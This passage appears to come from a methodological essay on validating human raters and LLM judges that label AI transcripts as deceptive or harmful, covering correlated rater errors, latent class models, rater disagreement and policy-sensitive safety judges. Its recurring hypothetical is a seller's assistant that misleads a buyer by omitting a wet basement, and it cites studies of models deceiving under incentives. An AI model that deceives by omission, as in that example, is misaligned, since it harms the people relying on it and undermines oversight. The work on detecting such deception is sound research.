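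Suppose Raters 1 and 2 are each right about 80 transcripts in 100. If they made independent mistakes, both would be wrong on 4 transcripts and they would agree on 68. But the same transcripts tend to fool them both, so both are wrong on 11 and they agree on 82. Rater 3 is right about 70 and makes unrelated mistakes, so Rater 3 agrees with each of the others on 62. The products are now 0.64, 0.24 and 0.24, and the method gives

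$$a_1^2 = \frac{0.64 \times 0.24}{0.24} = 0.64, \qquad a_1 = a_2 = 0.8, \qquad a_3 = 0.3$$

The estimated accuracies are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.65. The method underestimates the error rate of the two raters who share mistakes by half and slightly overestimates that of the rater who doesn't.

The researcher could not tell from the labels that anything was wrong. The table shows how 1,000 transcripts would be labeled if the raters shared mistakes as described, and how they would be labeled if the raters really had the estimated accuracies and made independent mistakes.

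| | Shared mistakes (0.8, 0.8, 0.7) | Independent mistakes (0.9, 0.9, 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 530 | 530 |
| Only Rater 1 differs | 90 | 90 |
| Only Rater 2 differs | 90 | 90 |
| Only Rater 3 differs | 290 | 290 |
| Rater 3 differs and is right | 77 | 6 or 7 |

Only the bottom row distinguishes the two, and filling it in requires an answer key. The method can also rank raters in the wrong order. If Rater 3 were the most accurate of the three, at 85%, the method would estimate Rater 3's accuracy at 76% and would still give Raters 1 and 2 90%.

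This could easily happen with the house transcript and others like it. Suppose Rater 1 is an automated judge and Rater 2 is a person. The assistant's list of good news is fluent and specific, and both raters mistake it for candour. Rater 3 reads the inspection report first and looks for what is missing. The judge and the person will get high accuracy estimates because they agree, and most of Rater 3's dissents will count as mistakes, although Rater 3 may be the only one who noticed that the assistant left out the basement. So adding a person to a panel of models offers little protection if the same text misleads them all.

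Models have further reasons to share mistakes. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, list shared training text, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment procedures, as well as distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Repeated answers from a single model are even more likely to share mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between a model's repeated answers about the same item, for every model and prompt it examined. A latent class model that treated those answers as independent was biased and too confident. The paper proposes adding a parameter for the correlation, which accounts for repeated answers from one language model but doesn't address a mistake that the language model makes every time.

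Independence can fail even when raters share no bias, because some transcripts are harder than others. Suppose every rater is right about 95% of the easy half of the transcripts and 65% of the hard half, for an overall accuracy of 80%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, two raters agree on 72.5% of transcripts, instead of the 68% expected if errors were independent across the whole sample. The method then estimates their accuracy at about 84%. That error is fairly small, but every realistic sample mixes easy and hard cases.

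Pepe and Janes conclude that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. They also conclude that researchers must justify their assumptions about dependence, partly from a clear definition of the disease and partly from biological knowledge of how the tests work. A team studying deception would likewise need to define deception and understand something about how its raters reach their answers.

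### What more raters and populations can repair

Adding raters makes the problem easier to detect. Suppose the team in the shared-mistakes example recruits Rater 4, who is right 70% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to anyone else's. Four raters give six rates of agreement for only four unknown accuracies, so the figures can now contradict the model. If all four were independent, the following products would be equal, because each is $a_1a_2a_3a_4$:

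$$(a_1a_2)(a_3a_4) = 0.64 \times 0.16 \approx 0.10 \qquad (a_1a_3)(a_2a_4) = 0.24 \times 0.24 \approx 0.06$$

They differ, so some of the raters must share mistakes, but the test doesn't show which ones. Raters 1 and 2 may be 80% accurate and share mistakes, as we supposed. But the same figures would arise if they were independent and 90% accurate, while Raters 3 and 4 were 65% accurate and shared mistakes. Each pattern of labels has the same frequency under both accounts, so again no number of transcripts could distinguish them.

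Medical statisticians have met this difficulty with more realistic models, which allow for dependence between tests. According to a National Institutes of Health summary of Albert and Dodd's *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004), the estimated error rates depend on which form of dependence the researcher assumes, and it is nearly impossible to tell from the data which form is right. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends that researchers ideally use what they know about how the tests work to decide in advance which are dependent. If Raters 1 and 2 read only the transcripts, while Raters 3 and 4 interviewed different buyers, these methods, rather than the labels, would give the team a reason to suspect that Raters 1 and 2 make related errors.

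Adding populations is of limited help. A team could follow Hui and Walter by comparing assistants that earn a bonus for a sale with assistants that don't. But the error rates must be the same in both groups, and a bonus might change how assistants deceive as well as how often. If it leads mainly to omissions, raters will probably miss more of the deception.

Adding populations doesn't remove the need for independence either. If raters behave the same way everywhere, each population's labels are a mixture of those given to deceptive transcripts and those given to honest ones, and only the proportions vary. Even many such mixtures don't reveal the two original sets of labels, just as a row of grey paints could come from black and white or from two less extreme greys. Assuming independence lets Hui and Walter recover the two sets, and they suggest the assumption is reasonable for tests with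 unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less plausible in their own example, where both tests look for a reaction in the skin of the arm. The confirmed patients provided a check on missed cases but not on false alarms.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove a more general result. If researchers put no limit on how the models' errors depend on one another, they can't learn anything from the labels about how many transcripts are deceptive. The models' answers could have the same distribution for deceptive transcripts as for honest ones, and then any share of deceptive transcripts, from none to all, would fit the data equally well. Assuming that deceptive transcripts get at least as many flags as honest ones doesn't help, because the two could still get the same number.

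They propose to use outside information about accuracy instead. If a judge flags a share $w$ of transcripts, and we know that it catches at least a share $c$ of deceptive ones and clears at least a share $h$ of honest ones, then the true share $\theta$ satisfies

$$\frac{w + h - 1}{h} \le \theta \le \frac{w}{c}$$

provided both limits lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the judge flags 30% of transcripts, catches at least 80% of the deceptive ones and clears at least 90% of the honest ones. Between 22% and 37.5% of the transcripts are then deceptive, however the judge's errors relate to anyone else's. In a study of toxic text with three models, keeping track of which model gave which answer, and using each model's own accuracy, gave a range about half as wide as just counting votes.

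A team can estimate $c$ and $h$ only from cases whose true labels it knows. According to the National Institutes of Health summary, even a small percentage of such cases makes the estimates insensitive to assumptions about dependence. For tuberculosis, a laboratory can determine the true labels by growing the bacteria. If a team studying deception determines them by majority vote, and the voters overlook the same omissions as the judge, $c$ will be too high and the correction will preserve the mistake.

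### What the hidden class is

Even if raters make independent mistakes, the hidden class may not be the one the researcher has in mind, because the method finds the division of the transcripts that best explains the raters' agreement. Suppose every rater responds to whether the assistant sounds evasive, with occasional independent slips. The model may estimate that they are all 90% accurate, but this would be their accuracy at judging whether the assistant sounds evasive, and the brusque assistant that disclosed the water might be in the "deceptive" class.

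In *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, Spencer (2008) distinguishes the latent class from the true class and collects cases in which researchers could compare them. In one, Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau surveyed 954 University of Maryland graduates and asked about bad grades in three ways, including whether they had ever received a D or an F and what their worst grade was. The university's records provided the true grades.

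| Question | Denied a bad grade, according to the latent class model | Denied a bad grade, according to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Ever received a D or F? | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| Ever received an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| Worst grade received? | 1.2% | 25.0% |

The percentages are shares of the people who had a bad grade. Presumably many of those who concealed it in one answer also concealed it in the others, so the model grouped them with the people who had nothing to conceal and identified the graduates who admit to a bad grade, not all those who had one. A judge and a panel that consistently overlook omissions would produce the same result, and the model's estimates of their miss rates would be very low.

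The errors can be large for physical measurements too. Spencer cites three hearing tests given to 666 people, for which the latent class model estimated false alarm rates of 13%, 13% and 31%. Comparison with a better test gave 40%, 36% and 54%. He extends a 1988 result by the statistician John Uebersax that explains why the estimated error rates tend to be too low. If the raters aren't too inaccurate, and the true label has no influence on their answers beyond what the hidden class explains, the estimated rates can't be higher than the true ones.

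Courts are a closer comparison with deception, because nobody has the answer key. Gastwirth and Sinclair applied Hui and Walter's model to 411 American burglary and car theft trials that had verdicts from both the judge and the jury, treating the two crimes as two populations. They estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and that judges would never convict an innocent one. The estimate for judges is almost worthless, because its standard error was 40 percentage points.

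Spencer also raises the problem that "guilty" is ambiguous. Suppose a defendant committed the burglary but the prosecution failed to prove it. The correct verdict is guilty if the question is what happened, and not guilty if the question is whether the evidence met the legal standard. It is unclear which meaning the model's hidden class represents. "Deceptive" could likewise mean that the assistant deceived the buyer or that the transcript is enough to show that it did. Raters who read only transcripts could agree closely about what the transcripts show, and the researcher could then report their result as a rate of actual deception.

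### One judge and a checklist

Latent class models need several raters, but many teams have only one judge and would like a measure of its reliability that doesn't require labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested some candidates, including the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20. Psychologists use it to see how consistently the questions in a test rank the people who take it. For a judge that checks each answer against $K$ yes-or-no items,

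$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers that the judge marks "yes" on item $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the answers' total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others.

Zhu assembled 210 short answers to science questions from prewritten sentences, so the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was known. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the answers. On the 180 for which its output was usable, it got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.5223 on its verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones. A perfect judge would have had almost the same KR-20, so the statistic did not measure this judge's accuracy.

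The near-equality was partly a coincidence. Random mistakes at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but Haiku's mistakes clustered within answers and questions, which raised it. With one judge and usable answers to only 13 questions, Zhu also can't rule out a difference of 0.05. The simulations are better evidence. When the error rate stayed at 4.72% and only the answers' variation in completeness changed, the average coefficient went from 0.01 to 0.68. A simulated judge with a 10% error rate scored 0.451 on one set of answers, while a judge with a 20% error rate scored 0.457 on a more varied set.

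A team could make its deception judge look more reliable by adding very dishonest and very honest assistants to the sample. Zhu makes a related criticism of *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, which treats reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. The paper's low reliability figures for coherence may be partly due to how little the answers differed in coherence.

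KR-20 also didn't show the direction of Haiku's mistakes. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, but Zhu needed the correct verdicts to find this out. For teams without labels, Zhu recommends rewording the judge's instructions several times and measuring how much the verdicts change. This does test the judge itself but, like Regnault's comparison of thermometers, it can't detect a mistake that the judge makes under every wording.

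## What does disagreement among raters show?

Raters can disagree without anyone making a mistake, although latent class models treat every disagreement as a sign that someone did. Suppose three of five raters call the house transcript "not deceptive" and two call it "deceptive". One of them may have skimmed it. The raters may have guessed differently about something the transcript doesn't show, such as whether the seller told the assistant to keep quiet about the water. The rubric may not say whether leaving something out counts as deception. Or all five may have read carefully and known the same facts, but have different concepts of deception.

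The labels alone can't show which explanation is right, but further experiments can.

| Source of disagreement | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Show raters the same transcript again a few weeks later. | Some labels change, and the raters say their earlier answer was a slip. |
| Missing facts | Give everyone the assistant's instructions and an interview with the buyer. | The labels converge. |
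| Vague instructions | Ask raters to mark every label that the rubric allows. | Many raters mark both. |
| Different concepts or values | Give raters all the facts about many similar transcripts. | The same raters take the same side each time. |

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, draws part of this distinction. It calls a task ambiguous if there is too little context to tell what a speaker meant, and vague if a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. More context would help with ambiguity but not vagueness.

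Rewriting the rubric can be a misleading test of whether vague instructions caused the disagreement. If the team adds a rule that omissions don't count, all five raters may answer "not deceptive" even if two of them still think the assistant deceived the buyer. They would have shown only that they can follow the rule. The team could remove the rubric afterwards and ask again. Raters who return to their old labels had a different concept of deception from the start.

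It is also hard to tell whether raters disagree about concepts or about values. One way to find out is to ask them a question that doesn't use the disputed word, such as whether the assistant should have mentioned the water. If all five say yes, they probably disagree only about what to call its silence. If they split again, they disagree about what a seller's assistant owes a buyer.

### Forced choice and response sets

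Most studies make raters pick one label, which is called forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues compare forced choice with response sets, in which raters select every label they consider reasonable. They call a task indeterminate when more than one rating can be correct.

Suppose two panels of ten people read the house transcript. In each panel, three people think only "deceptive" is reasonable, two think only "not deceptive" is, and five think either is. Panel A's members work for a consumer group, and four of the five who accept either label choose "deceptive" to be on the safe side. Panel B's members are used to giving people the benefit of the doubt, and only one of the five who accept either label chooses "deceptive".

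| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Find "deceptive" reasonable | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Find "not deceptive" reasonable | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Choose "deceptive" when they must pick one | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Majority label | deceptive | not deceptive |

A judge that labels the transcript "deceptive" is right according to Panel A and wrong according to Panel B, even though the panels agree about everything in the transcript.

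Guerdan and colleagues write the path from a panel's views to its labels as

$$O = F(E\,\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ gives the share of raters who would endorse each response set if they worked carefully. The matrix $E$ contains the chances that error turns one response set into another, and $F$ contains the chances of choosing each label from a given set. $O$ is the resulting share of raters who choose each label. If Panel A makes no errors, $E$ changes nothing and the equation becomes

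$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7\\0.3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0.8\\0 & 1 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.2\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

For Panel B, 0.2 and 0.8 trade places in the last column of $F$, and the result is 0.4 and 0.6.

Suppose one in ten of the people who find both labels reasonable overlooks the omission and endorses only "not deceptive". In a large panel with Panel A's habits, the share choosing "deceptive" falls from 70% to 66%, a much smaller change than the 30-point difference between the two panels.

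Researchers can't tell from forced-choice labels which answers each rater found reasonable. If seven people thought only "deceptive" was reasonable and three thought only "not deceptive" was, their labels would look just like Panel A's, but they would disagree much more sharply. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this problem remains even when raters make no errors, unless the task offers a separate answer for every set of labels a rater could find reasonable. With two labels, adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable is enough.

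In their simulations, one rating per item from a task with this extra answer was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it. Rater error also affected the choice of judge less than forced choice did, even at an error rate of 30%. A rater's error counts against every judge that labels the item correctly, so it changes their ranking little. Forced choice changes the ranking more because judges differ in how they choose between two reasonable labels. The simulations assume that all raters have the same chance of error and the same habits when forced to choose, which is probably not true of real panels.

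### Choosing a judge of toxicity

Guerdan and colleagues also tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity, using online comments that people had already rated. Each person had chosen one answer per comment, and the researchers could recover three categories from the data: "very toxic", "toxic", and a combined category for "not toxic" and "hard to say". Because the raters hadn't been asked for response sets, the researchers assumed that a share $\beta$ of those in the combined category would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable, and repeated the analysis for several values of $\beta$.

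They then measured how often each judge would agree with people about whether to block a comment. A comment counts as one that people would block if at least half of them find "toxic" a reasonable label for it. The results for two of the judges are below.

| | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

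The usual procedure is to choose the judge that agrees most with the majority label. That judge is Sonnet in every column, because changing $\beta$ doesn't change anyone's forced-choice answer. But Mistral Small makes better decisions once $\beta$ reaches 0.3.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets, though the gap may be much smaller for a typical team.

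The reversal in the toxicity experiment doesn't show that Mistral Small can tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Its score rises from 0.06 to 1.00, making it the best judge at $\beta = 0.4$, but we would see the same rise if it blocked nearly every comment and the higher $\beta$ turned nearly every comment into one that people would block. The experiment still shows that the choice of $\beta$ matters a lot, since raising it from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments.

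Guerdan and colleagues defend a value of 0.3 or more because the two models closest to human ratings, Sonnet and Mistral Small, produced values of 0.32 and 0.44 when they acted as raters. The other three models produced values between 0.04 and 0.11. These values are weak evidence about people, and a team could get better evidence fairly cheaply by asking a few hundred raters for response sets.

### True statements that the speaker believes are false

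Psychologists had a similar dispute about whether a statement that happens to be true can be a lie. Suppose the seller's assistant has the inspection report for the wrong house. The report describes a wet basement, so the assistant has every reason to think this basement is wet. It tells the buyer that the basement is dry, and by luck this is true.

Turri and Turri (2015) concluded from their experiments that people don't count a true statement as a lie, even if the speaker believes it is false. Wiegmann and colleagues (2016) concluded that people do. They argued that the answer options in the earlier experiments had led participants to give answers that the researchers misinterpreted.

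Suppose raters have to choose between "the assistant tried to lie and succeeded" and "the assistant tried to lie but failed". A rater may pick "failed" because the buyer ended up with a true belief about the basement, although she would have answered yes to "Did the assistant lie?" A plain yes-or-no question has the opposite problem. A rater who thinks that lies have to be false may still answer yes because "no" would seem to excuse the assistant.

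Asking for response sets would help only with raters who think both answers are reasonable. A rater who is using the answer to comment on the assistant's honesty needs a separate question about honesty. The researcher could ask whether the statement was true, then whether the assistant was trying to mislead the buyer, and only then whether it lied. If the split over lying disappears, the two groups probably had the same concept of lying and were answering different questions, but if it persists, it becomes more likely that their concepts differ.

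An automated judge's prompt can create the same ambiguity. If a team validated its judge with one set of answer options but used another in its benchmark, it would be relying on agreement about a different question.

### Differences between groups of raters

Raters' disagreement about harm may reflect their backgrounds. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* asked 17,280 people to rate 20 comments each from a pool of 107,620, and recorded their demographic details. Each comment received only about three ratings on average, so the design is better for finding patterns across many comments than for learning how people divide over any one of them. DICES, a 2023 dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, is better for studying how people divide over a single conversation, because a large and varied group rated each one.

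Because of these differences, the composition of a panel can decide the gold label. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another think a joke is harmful. If the first group makes up 70% of the panel and the second makes up the rest, 51% of raters will call the joke harmful, and so will the majority label. If the groups are the same size, only 45% will, and the majority label changes to "not harmful" even though the views within each group are the same.

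Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) describes a system that lets content moderators explicitly choose whose views a toxicity classifier should reflect. When moderators made their own selections, 14% of the classifier's decisions changed. This seems a reasonable way to run a forum, where moderators already decide what to allow, but a researcher can't use it to determine which selection measures toxicity correctly.

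Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain a difference between groups, since there is usually no reason for one group to skim more than another, yet a majority vote would treat the difference as noise. The groups may differ in what they know rather than in what they value. For example, the joke may use a word that only one of them recognises as a slur. A researcher can test this by explaining the word to everyone and asking again. If the second group's figure rises from 30% to 60%, its members were missing a fact. If it stays at 30%, the groups probably differ about how much such jokes matter or about what "harmful" covers.

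### Seven judges of harm

Automated judges disagree with one another too. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, used seven judges to label about 563,000 model responses as harmful or safe. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.232. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from almost none (kappa 0.033) to fairly good (0.668).

Jeon and colleagues found that the judges disagreed systematically. Some mainly check whether a model complied with a request, while others look for content that falls into listed categories of harm. Suppose a child asks a chatbot for a cruel rhyme about a classmate, and it agrees but writes something harmless. The chatbot has complied, but the rhyme fits no category of harm. Jeon and colleagues therefore describe their combined labels as a blend of "different notions of harmfulness".

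The pairs support this explanation. The two judges with a kappa of 0.033 both ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with different instructions, while the two with a kappa of 0.668 ran on models from different companies. If the disagreement came mainly from the models' abilities, we would expect the judges that share a model to agree more. However, one of the Haiku judges gives a graded score, and a poorly chosen cutoff for turning that score into a yes or no could also produce a very low kappa.

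To get cleaner labels, the team kept only responses that every judge called safe or at least five of the seven called harmful. This removed 45% of the data and raised kappa to 0.805. We can learn little about the judges from the higher kappa, because the team selected the responses for agreement. Suppose seven judges each flag a fifth of all responses completely at random. Their kappa is zero across all responses but about 0.68 on those that pass the same filter.

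Jeon and colleagues wanted to train a classifier on clear examples, and the filter may still be useful for that. But the classifier would learn little about the contested cases, on which the seven judges' definitions differ. Their separate test set cannot show which definition is right either, because its labels describe the requests and not the models' answers, and a model can answer a harmful request safely.

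### Rewording the policy

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether judges respond to a safety policy's meaning or only to its wording. They gave judges a written policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked whether each agent had acted safely. They then changed the policy and kept the records the same.

Some rewrites changed a policy's wording but kept its meaning. They might restructure sentences, replace "must not" with "is prohibited from", or collect the exceptions at the beginning. Three people had to agree that each of these rewrites preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including its scope, its exceptions and the level of risk it allowed. Other changes deliberately altered the meaning by replacing a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks.

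Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt is identical, so Weng and colleagues subtracted the rate at which this happens from the first set of results.

| Judge | Changes on an identical rerun | Extra changes when only the wording differs | Changes from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
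| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The middle column averages the three kinds of rewrite. Moving the exceptions changed the most verdicts for every small judge except Gemini, including 9.1% of DeepSeek's beyond the background rate. Weng and colleagues call this the largest effect, but they also report 10.4% for Gemini when they restructured the sentences.

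The researchers conclude that judges respond about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones. Their figures don't support this, since the lenient policy changed many times more verdicts than rewrites that kept the meaning the same. All but one of the 516 changes under the lenient policy also went from unsafe to safe, as they should have. The rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately sampled many cases where people's strict and lenient labels differ. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one frontier model in the study, showed no extra changes when the meaning stayed the same.

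The small judges' sensitivity to wording is still a problem. Weng and colleagues call a change of verdict unreasonable if the rewrite kept the meaning and the case was clear, meaning that people's strict and lenient labels agreed. Between 18% and 43% of the small judges' changes were unreasonable. But changes scattered at random would be unreasonable about 30% of the time, because half of the cases in the main sample were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure was 31%, which could easily be due to chance.

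The clear cases alone give better evidence. On these, equivalent rewrites changed 2.7% to 6.5% of the small judges' verdicts beyond the background rate, excluding answers the software couldn't read. The judges also tended to change their verdicts on different cases, and we would expect more overlap if the cases themselves were the main cause. This disagreement resembles carelessness more than a difference in concepts, but rerunning the judge with the same wording wouldn't expose it.

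A judge's stability also depends on the policy it is given. GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest extra changes of the four small judges under the original policy and the most under a second one. A team that writes its own policy on deception therefore has to rerun the test with that policy.

### One label or the whole distribution?

Teams usually reduce this disagreement to one label per item. They could instead keep the distribution of ratings, which distinguishes a transcript that seven of ten raters call deceptive from one that all ten do. A judge would then count as accurate if it answered "deceptive" 70% of the time on the first transcript, and as overconfident if it always gave that answer.

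Keeping a distribution can also improve the judge's scores. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score before it gives one. Wang, Zhang and Choi found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the average of these scores, weighted by probability, consistently did better than the most likely score. Suppose a judge gives a response a 40% chance of scoring 2 for deceptiveness, 30% of scoring 3 and 30% of scoring 4. The most likely score is 2, but the average is 2.9 because it includes the 60% chance of a higher score.

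The best argument for a single label is that some disagreements are mistakes. Huyut corrected nine of his codes after learning about the missing identity check, and keeping the old ones as a minority opinion would have added nothing. An adjudicator who can consult the full record will often correct such errors, while a distribution keeps them. A distribution also depends on who was recruited, as the joke example showed. And a company eventually has to block an answer or let it through. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff is a matter of policy, even when the team has collected response sets.

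Adjudication makes sense when raters disagree because of carelessness or missing facts. Disagreements are harder to resolve when the raters have made no mistake. Anyone who assigns a single label in those cases either assumes that the raters share a concept with a definite answer or imposes one, as a published policy does.

Using the distribution of ratings requires a weaker assumption, but researchers can easily read too much or too little into the distribution. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which compares judge designs using human ratings of toxicity and sentiment, treats disagreement among the raters as measurement uncertainty. That is right only if the raters share one idea of toxicity.

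To tell whether raters share a concept, a team has to record who gave which label, because the distribution of labels for each item can be the same either way. Suppose ten raters label 20 transcripts in which an assistant leaves something out, and six of the ten call each one deceptive. If it is always the same six, the panel probably has two concepts of deception, one that includes omissions and one that doesn't. If the six change from transcript to transcript, the raters more likely share one concept that is unclear about omissions. The distributions and Fleiss' kappa are identical in both cases.

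The difference affects the team's reported result. Suppose the sample also contains 10 outright lies, which everyone calls deceptive, and 70 honest transcripts. If the same six raters always count omissions as deceptive, their deception rate is 30% and the other four raters' rate is 10%. A majority vote gives 30% and leaves out the narrower definition. Averaging everyone's labels gives 22%, which isn't the rate under either definition. Reporting both rates, each with its definition, would be more informative.

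## How much of deception or harm can be settled by facts?

Raters may agree about everything that happened in a transcript but disagree about whether it was deceptive, because some count omissions as deception and others don't. Breaking the definition of deception into its parts helps show how much experiments could do to settle this dispute.

### The parts of deception

*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), a study of whether deception leaves traces in writing style, defines deceiving as trying to make someone believe a proposition that you believe is false. The deceiver doesn't have to state the proposition. For example, Bob asks where Jim is, and Alice replies that she saw him in the cafeteria. She deceives Bob if she also saw Jim leave and expects Bob to think he is still there. The house transcript has the same form if the assistant was trying to make the buyer think the basement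 was dry.

The 2019 definition requires only an attempt, whereas the traditional one requires the attempt to succeed. If a neighbour had already told the buyer about the water, the assistant could still have deceived her under the 2019 definition, but not under the traditional one.

Experiments can establish something about every part of deception, and each part also leaves something to judgement.

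| Part | What could establish it | What remains for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A statement or omission | Compare the transcript with the inspection report. | Which omissions matter, and whether an omission can deceive at all |
| Falsity | Look in the basement. | What a list of true statements implies |
| The speaker's belief | Ask the assistant about the basement when nobody is buying. | Whether its answer shows a belief |
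| An aim to mislead | Vary the assistant's bonus and what the buyer already knows. | Whether a pattern of behaviour amounts to an aim |

The top row looks the most factual, but an inspection report may contain a hundred findings, and an assistant that leaves out the make of the boiler deceives nobody. Somebody has to decide which findings matter. Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, automate this decision. Their system splits what the assistant was told into single facts and gives each fact a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3 (decisive). It then scores from 0 to 1 how far the answer manipulates each fact in four ways: leaving it out, misstating it, changing the subject and obscuring it. If $m_i$ is the average of the four scores for fact $i$, the answer's overall score is

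$$M = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the roof and the wiring each have a weight of 2, the kitchen 1 and the basement 3. The answer treats the roof, wiring and kitchen fairly but leaves out the basement, so $m$ is 0.25 for the basement and 0 for everything else. $M$ is then 0.75/8, or about 0.09. If the basement had a weight of 1, $M$ would be 0.25/6, or about 0.04. A survey could show how much the water would lower buyers' offers, but not how large a drop makes a fact decisive.

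It can also be unclear what a speaker intends to mislead someone about. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) discusses a man who tells a customer that a flat has been renovated when he doesn't believe it has. He may want her to believe that it has been renovated, or only that he thinks so. A definition that mentions only her belief about him leaves out the intention to deceive her about the flat.

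### How people weigh the parts

Coleman and Kay (1981), in *Prototype semantics*, tested which of three elements matter when English speakers call something a lie: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight stories, one for each combination of elements, and asked people how far the character in each story could be said to have lied.

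The scores rose by degrees as stories gained elements. If all three elements were necessary, the seven stories that lacked at least one should have counted equally as not lying. In 19 pairs of the eight stories, one story has every element of the other and at least one more. In all 19, most people gave the higher score to the story with more elements, and 18 of the results were significant at the 1% level. Coleman and Kay ranked the elements by comparing stories that differed in exactly two of them. Belief mattered most, followed by the intention to deceive and then actual falsity.

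An assistant that believes the basement is wet but says it is dry comes closer to lying, even if it happens to be right, than one that is honestly mistaken. Turri and Turri, who argue that lies have to be false, found a similar pattern in their first experiment. Nearly 80% of participants called a dishonest but true statement a lie, and only 10% said the same of an honest but false one.

This ranking is inconvenient for anyone validating a judge, because falsity is usually the easiest element to check and a language model's belief is among the hardest. The ranking also doesn't establish where lying begins. hellog's *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), a post on a Japanese blog about the history of English, interprets the results as showing that people broadly agree on what a typical lie is and how far a case departs from it, but disagree about how far a case can depart and still be a lie.

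Coleman and Kay chose the three elements by introspection, so the study depended on their own intuitions as well as the participants'. The experiment could have shown that one of the elements made no difference, but it couldn't have revealed an element they hadn't thought of, such as whether the speaker had a duty to tell the listener the truth. The study was also about lying, and falsity may matter even less for deception, since people can deceive with true statements.

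### Knowing what a lie is and spotting one

People who know what a lie is are still bad at telling when someone is lying. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. On average, they were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of the lies but took 39% of the true statements for lies. If half of the statements were lies, the average person's kappa against the facts would be 0.08. Police officers and psychologists seem to do no better than students.

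Nothing in these results suggests that the participants misunderstood the word "lie". They lacked information about what the speakers knew, so most of their mistakes were probably about the facts rather than about what counts as a lie. The experimenters could count the mistakes only because they knew who was lying.

The 54% figure doesn't apply directly to people who label transcripts, since they can reread the conversation and may have the inspection report. With the report, they can easily see that "the basement is dry" is false. But raters who have only the conversation are in much the same position as Bond and DePaulo's participants, and a judge that agreed with them perfectly could still miss about half of the lies. Raters can therefore understand what deception is and still be a poor standard for a judge.

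### Cases whose facts researchers fix in advance

Researchers often can't say which of two judges is right about an ordinary model output. Asad and colleagues had three more models relabel 600 responses, and these models' agreement with the original judge ranged from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63. They point out that this doesn't measure accuracy, because no true deception label exists for those responses.

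Researchers can avoid part of this problem by constructing cases. For example, they can decide that a house's basement is wet, write an inspection report that says so, and check that the assistant can find this in the report. The judge then reviews the assistant's conversation with a buyer. If the assistant says the basement is dry and the judge finds nothing false, the judge is wrong, even if every rater on a panel made the same mistake.

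*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, the paper on KnownLieBench, uses this method for customer service. Before each conversation, with no customer present and no mention of a business incentive, the researchers give the model the policy and the customer's record. They then ask a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method. They score the conversation for deception only if the model answers correctly. When the customer was entitled to the remedy, the models they report answered between 89% and 100% of the questions correctly.

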